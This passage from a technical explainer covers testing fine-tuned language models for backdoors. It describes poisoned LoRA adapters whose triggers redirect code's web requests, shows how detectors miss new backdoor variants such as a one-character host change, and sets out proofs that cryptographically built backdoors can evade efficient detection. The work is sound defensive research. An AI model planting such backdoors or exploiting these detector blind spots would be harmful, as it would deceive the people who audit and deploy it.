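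The rows are not directly comparable because WeightWatch and the last local-volume test score inputs, while the others score models, and each method was tested on its own networks and attacks. No shared benchmark covers both families, and the curvature count and learning coefficient have no detection scores to include.

The direct methods also take less computation once the preparation is complete. WeightWatch decomposes the weight difference once and then makes about 1,200 comparisons for each token. Z-PEFT works from the small matrices *A* and *B* without running the language model. Their main drawback is that WeightWatch needs the base model, and the two classifiers need many examples of the kind of backdoor they are meant to find, or of something similar. An effective parameter count needs no examples of backdoors, which would be an advantage against a new attack if the count were sensitive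 enough.

PADBench could provide the missing comparison. One condition has 500 adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model. If each estimate took about 3.5 hours, as reported for the largest Pythia model, measuring the learning coefficient of all 500 would take around 1,750 hours on one graphics processor, or nine days on eight. Researchers know the triggers, so they could measure clean and triggered inputs separately. They could also test whether the count rises with the backdoor's success rate, which for one dataset ranges from 11% with AdaLoRA to 93% with ordinary LoRA. If the count reflects the backdoor itself, the gap between poisoned and benign adapters should be much smaller with AdaLoRA than with ordinary LoRA.

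## Running a before-and-after test and reading the result

The best experimental design for a before-and-after test with an effective parameter count comes from a study that used a different measure. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned a 270-million-parameter model 1,520 times. Some of the resulting models had a backdoor that made their code send web requests to the wrong host. A script summarised each weight difference on one page, and a language model read the page and decided whether the fine-tuning had done anything suspicious.

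### The procedure

1. Write down the suspected kind of change, such as a detector for a rare phrase that switches on an existing behaviour, and the result that would count as a detection. Bulut decided in advance that the method had to flag at least 75% of the backdoored models and at most nine of 320 clean ones.
2. Choose a count that the available access permits. Only degrees of freedom require the training data and retraining.
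3. Choose the inputs and use the same ones for every model. If the fine-tuning set is available, it is usually the best choice.
4. Calibrate the estimator on networks with known answers. Then install a harmless backdoor of the suspected kind in a copy of the base model and confirm that the count rises. Change no settings after this.
5. Measure the base model.
6. Fine-tune the base model on trusted data many times, with a new random seed each time. Match the suspect's data size, number of steps, learning rate and adapter rank, and measure every model.
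7. Measure the suspect.
8. Compare the suspect's count with the whole spread of benign counts, not only with their average.

Training the benign models will often take most of the extra computing time. Bulut's 1,520 models took 38.5 hours to train and check on one workstation, but they were tiny by current standards.

A company that ordered the fine-tune can ask for the training settings. Someone who downloads a model can usually read the adapter rank from the file but may have to guess the learning rate and the number of steps. In that case, training benign models at several plausible settings is safer than picking one, although it widens the benign spread and makes a small backdoor harder to detect.

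### Why the base model is the wrong comparison

Suppose the base model has a count of 20,000 and the suspect has 20,600. If 20 matched benign models average 20,580, with a standard deviation of 15, the suspect's rise of 600 is unremarkable, because its count is only 20 above their average, or about 1.3 standard deviations. The base model's count doesn't affect this comparison, because subtracting it from both the suspect's count and the benign average leaves the gap between them unchanged. Measuring the base model is still useful, because it shows how much ordinary fine-tuning changes the count.

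Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a similar problem when looking for trigger words. Khilar measured how strongly a fine-tune's weight change acts on each token in the vocabulary. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model, the scores correlated at 0.78, so they mostly reflected the base model. The trigger stood out only after Khilar compared each token's score with its usual score in a few clean fine-tunes.

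One benign model is not enough either, because it can't show how much the effects of harmless fine-tuning vary. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) measured how far adapters shifted the direction of activity associated with refusing requests in Llama-3.1-8B. Five backdoored adapters shifted it more than the single clean adapter did, but the clean one shifted it too.

An examiner who wants a 1% false alarm rate without assuming anything about how the benign counts are distributed needs at least 99 benign models. If the suspect is clean and its training matched theirs, its count is equally likely to have any rank among them. A clean suspect therefore has the highest count half the time with one benign model, one time in 20 with 19, and one time in 100 with 99.

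### How many estimates to make

Random error in the estimates adds to the variation between models. Suppose a backdoor adds 10 effective parameters and each estimate has a standard deviation of 20. The examiner wants an 80% chance of detecting the backdoor and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting only a rise as evidence. For a comparison of two models, the number of estimates needed for each is

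2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × (20/10)² ≈ 50

Here 1.645 is the number of standard errors that random error exceeds 5% of the time, and 0.842 is the extra margin needed for an 80% chance of detection.

Averaging 50 estimates reduces the standard error for each model from 20 to about 2.8, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 4. The examiner flags the suspect if the measured difference exceeds 1.645 × 4, or about 6.6. If the true difference is 10, the measured difference exceeds this threshold about 80% of the time.

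The number of estimates needed grows with the square of the precision required. Detecting a backdoor that added one effective parameter instead of 10 would take about 5,000 estimates per model. The reported time for one estimate of the largest Pythia model's learning coefficient is 3.5 hours. At that rate, even the 100 estimates in the first example would take 350 hours.

Repeating the estimates reduces only the random error. If mismatched training settings inflate the suspect's estimates by 10, a clean suspect looks exactly like the backdoored one in the example. With 50 estimates per model, the examiner would wrongly flag the clean suspect about 80% of the time, and with more estimates, almost always.

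Repeating the estimates also does not remove real variation between benign models. If their true counts have a standard deviation of 15, a backdoor that adds 10 would raise the suspect model's count by only two thirds of a standard deviation. The test would then detect it about 16% of the time, even with unlimited estimates and benign models. For an 80% chance of detection, the standard deviation of the benign counts could be at most about 4.

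Spreading the estimates over several benign models is therefore better than running them all on one. Five estimates on each of ten models take as many runs of the estimator as 50 on a single model, and give the benign average the same amount of random measurement error. They also show how much harmless fine-tunes differ.

### From one suspect to a whole repository

A test that works well on one suspicious model can be almost useless for scanning thousands of ordinary ones. Suppose a repository has 100,000 adapters, 100 of them backdoored, and a detector catches 90% of the backdoored adapters with a false alarm rate of 1%. It would flag about 90 backdoored adapters and 999 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged adapters would be backdoored.

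| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapters | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are right, or about 8%. For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%.

Published tests are usually too small to establish such a low rate. The detector in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) makes no mistakes on 50 benign and 50 backdoored adapters for each of three base models. But a detector with a false alarm rate of 5.8% would have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 50 benign adapters. Such a detector would wrongly flag about 5,800 adapters in the repository. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.09% would take about 3,300 benign adapters with no false alarms.

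Bulut's test used more clean models, so its false alarm rate is more informative. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false alarm rate of 2.2%, with an upper 95% confidence limit of 4.1%. If the same rates held in the repository, fewer than 4% of the flagged models would be backdoored.

Flags from other kinds of detector also become less reliable when bad cases are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that, despite an AUROC of 0.879, produced about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the cases were attacks. The paper's results also depended heavily on which harmless cases were included. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested language models as judges of hidden intentions in other models, and the share of correct flags fell sharply when only 5% of the cases were bad.

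The detector in the repository example would still help decide which adapters to examine next, since it narrows 100,000 to 1,089 and misses only ten of the backdoored ones. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, running it on those 1,089 would leave 81 backdoored adapters and about ten clean ones.

Repeating the same count would not be an independent check, because a harmless model with an unusually high count will probably have a high count again. Bulut found this kind of persistence when the language model again flagged five of the seven clean models it had wrongly flagged, after Bulut changed the description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do.

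A test of behaviour is a better second step. In one of Bulut's comparisons, the script ran the base and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. From this list, the language model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models, compared with 40 from the weights. That difference could be due to chance. For LoRA adapters, the language model flagged 41 of 48 backdoored adapters from the list and none from the weights, which is too large a difference to be due to chance.

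### How the test fails

Several faults can produce a convincing difference between a suspect and its controls, or hide a real one.

| Fault | How it shows | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The suspect trained for longer | Benign counts approach the suspect's when the benign models train for as many steps | Match the number of steps and compare training losses |
| The suspect memorised harmless data | The rise comes from examples that the model can recite, and controls with equally repetitive data show it too | Match the amount of repetition |
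| The optimiser or learning rate differed | Clean models trained with the suspect's settings also exceed the threshold | Match the settings or try several |
| Each condition used one seed | The difference shrinks or reverses after retraining | Use many seeds and treat each as one observation |
| The threshold was tuned on the backdoors being tested | Detection falls on new models or new kinds of backdoor | Fix the threshold on separate models |

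A difference in training settings can look like a backdoor, as it did to Khilar's detector. The detector's threshold had produced no false alarms on clean models trained in the usual way, but in a later test it flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every weight change to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that test. An effective parameter count might need a similar correction, but rescaling a model's weight change would also change its behaviour, so matching the training settings is safer.

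To account for differences between seeds, Bulut built a matched set of backdoored and clean models for each of 16 seeds. The models in a set trained on the same prompts, and only the answers to the triggered prompts differed. Because models that share a seed are not independent, Bulut calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole seeds. The 95% interval for the share of backdoored models detected was 73% to 96%.

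The choice of threshold can greatly change a result. One of Bulut's simpler detectors, a statistical classifier that read the same page, flagged 15 of the 47 backdoored models and no clean ones when its threshold was chosen on earlier models. It flagged 40 when Bulut instead chose the threshold on the test models, allowing no more false alarms than the language model had made. Some of the gain came from permitting more false alarms. In practice, an examiner could not choose a threshold this way because they would have no labelled test models.

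A fixed threshold can miss new kinds of backdoor. The language model caught 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to a destination Bulut had not used when designing the method, but none of the 12 that changed one character of the host name.

Such faults are common in research on backdoor defences. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers and found that 73% of the defences had been tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of small images. About 42% of the papers did not consider an attacker who knows the defence. Most did not discuss how the defence affects a clean model, which is the most worrying omission for a test that depends on benign comparisons. Only about 5% reported running time.

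Abad and colleagues also ran some of the defences ten times under the same conditions. For more than half of them, the remaining attack success rate varied widely between runs. Default settings that worked on one dataset often failed on another. Most of this research concerns image classifiers, so the percentages may not hold for language models, but there is no obvious reason to expect studies of parameter counts to be free of the same mistakes.

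### What a high count or a null result permits

A suspect well above the benign spread has probably learned something that the controls did not. That could be a backdoor, an undeclared but harmless skill, or a shortcut picked up from its data. Reese and colleagues call exploitable shortcuts "natural trojans" and give the example of a classifier that always associates cows with grass. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the structure of the training data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs in the data naturally.

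The purpose of the fine-tuning therefore matters as much as the size of the change. Bulut gave the language model a short description of what each fine-tune was supposed to do. When the description allowed the redirected requests, the language model flagged only one of the 47 models. A parameter count cannot show whether a change was allowed, so a high count should lead to tests of what the model does before anyone draws a conclusion.

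A null result, meaning no unusual rise, limits how large a hidden change could be on the chosen inputs. In the example with 50 estimates per model, if the two averages are equal, a true rise of more than about 6.6 effective parameters is unlikely. If the benign counts have a standard deviation of 15, the limit is about 25 even with many benign models. A simple backdoor could need only a few directions, so neither limit would rule one out. A null result on clean inputs also provides no evidence about dormant computation.

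A null result is more reassuring when the test detects real backdoors more often. Suppose an examiner initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, and uses a test with a 5% false alarm rate.

| Chance of detecting a real backdoor | Suspicion after a null result | Suspicion after a flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 16% | 8.9% | 26% |

A negative result from the weaker test hardly changes the examiner's opinion, which is why the calibration step includes a planted backdoor. Bulut's method flagged no clean LoRA adapters, but it also flagged no backdoored ones, so its lack of false positives is not reassuring.

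A null result also doesn't show that the training data were clean, because the poisoned examples may not have installed a working backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tried 21 phrases, including the real trigger, on adapters trained with different numbers of poisoned examples. With zero or five poisoned examples, the highest attack rate for any phrase was 2%. It rose to 28% with 15 examples and 100% with 25. The adapter with five poisoned examples was trained on tampered data but had no working backdoor to find. Researchers should check that each planted backdoor works before counting a failure to detect it as a miss. Bulut did this and excluded one of the 48 models with the main backdoor.

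### When no efficient detector can exist

The procedure begins with a particular suspicion because a detector has to assume something about the attacker, whether or not its designers state the assumption. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that, except in very small problems, no detector can work against every possible attacker. They stress that this does not prevent detection in specific cases.

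Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker starts with a function that gives yes-or-no answers. After seeing a randomly chosen trigger, the attacker replaces the function with one that answers differently on the trigger but agrees with the original on almost all other inputs. The defender then receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which, a task where guessing succeeds half the time.

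A defender with unlimited computing power can often win. The defender collects the function's answers on random inputs, uses them to predict its answer on the given input, and repeats this with new samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the actual answer, the input is probably the trigger. The defender's chance of winning is at least

1 − 15*dε*

where *ε* is the largest share of inputs on which the two functions may differ. The other quantity, *d*, is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of this type can give every possible combination of answers. It measures the capacity of the whole class of functions, so it is not an effective parameter count. If *d* is 1,000 and the functions differ on at most one input in a million, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. If *d* is a billion, the formula promises more than guessing only when they differ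 on fewer than one input in 30 billion.

Christiano and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no defender with realistic limits on computing time can do noticeably better than guessing if the attacker may use any program of manageable size. This holds even though the defender can read the whole program and has the triggering input. A defender using a before-and-after count has to judge the model without that input, which is harder still. Christiano and colleagues gave the defender an input because earlier work had shown that undetectable backdoors can exist when the defender has only the model.

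Despite these results, some backdoors can be found quickly. For small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, Christiano and colleagues describe a very fast defence that works when all inputs are equally likely. The defender counts the questions used for the given input, and an unusually long series suggests a special case. Like a parameter count, this defence looks at how the function computes its answer, but it needs the triggering input.

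The impossibility result requires an attacker who deliberately constructs the altered function and keeps some information secret. Someone who carelessly fine-tunes on contaminated data does neither. Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce the construction in their proof, though they warn that trained networks can be hard to understand in a less formal sense. The guarantee for unlimited defenders doesn't cover accidental backdoors either, because it requires a randomly chosen trigger, and an accidental trigger comes from patterns in the data.

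*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can learn the rule that identifies triggers from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together for an easy rule, and both stayed at chance for a hard one.

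However, Kaneko's defender already has inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which an examiner with only a suspect model lacks. The proof is about reconstructing the trigger rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists, so it does not show that any parameter count will rise.

An organisation that did the fine-tuning itself is in a better position than either theory assumes. Hilton suggests in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that a defender who could see how the model was built might avoid the impossibility result, and recommends examining the training data and the model during training. The organisation could save copies of the model throughout fine-tuning and measure the effective parameter count of each. If the count rose suddenly compared with benign runs at the same step, the examples used just before the rise would be the first to inspect.
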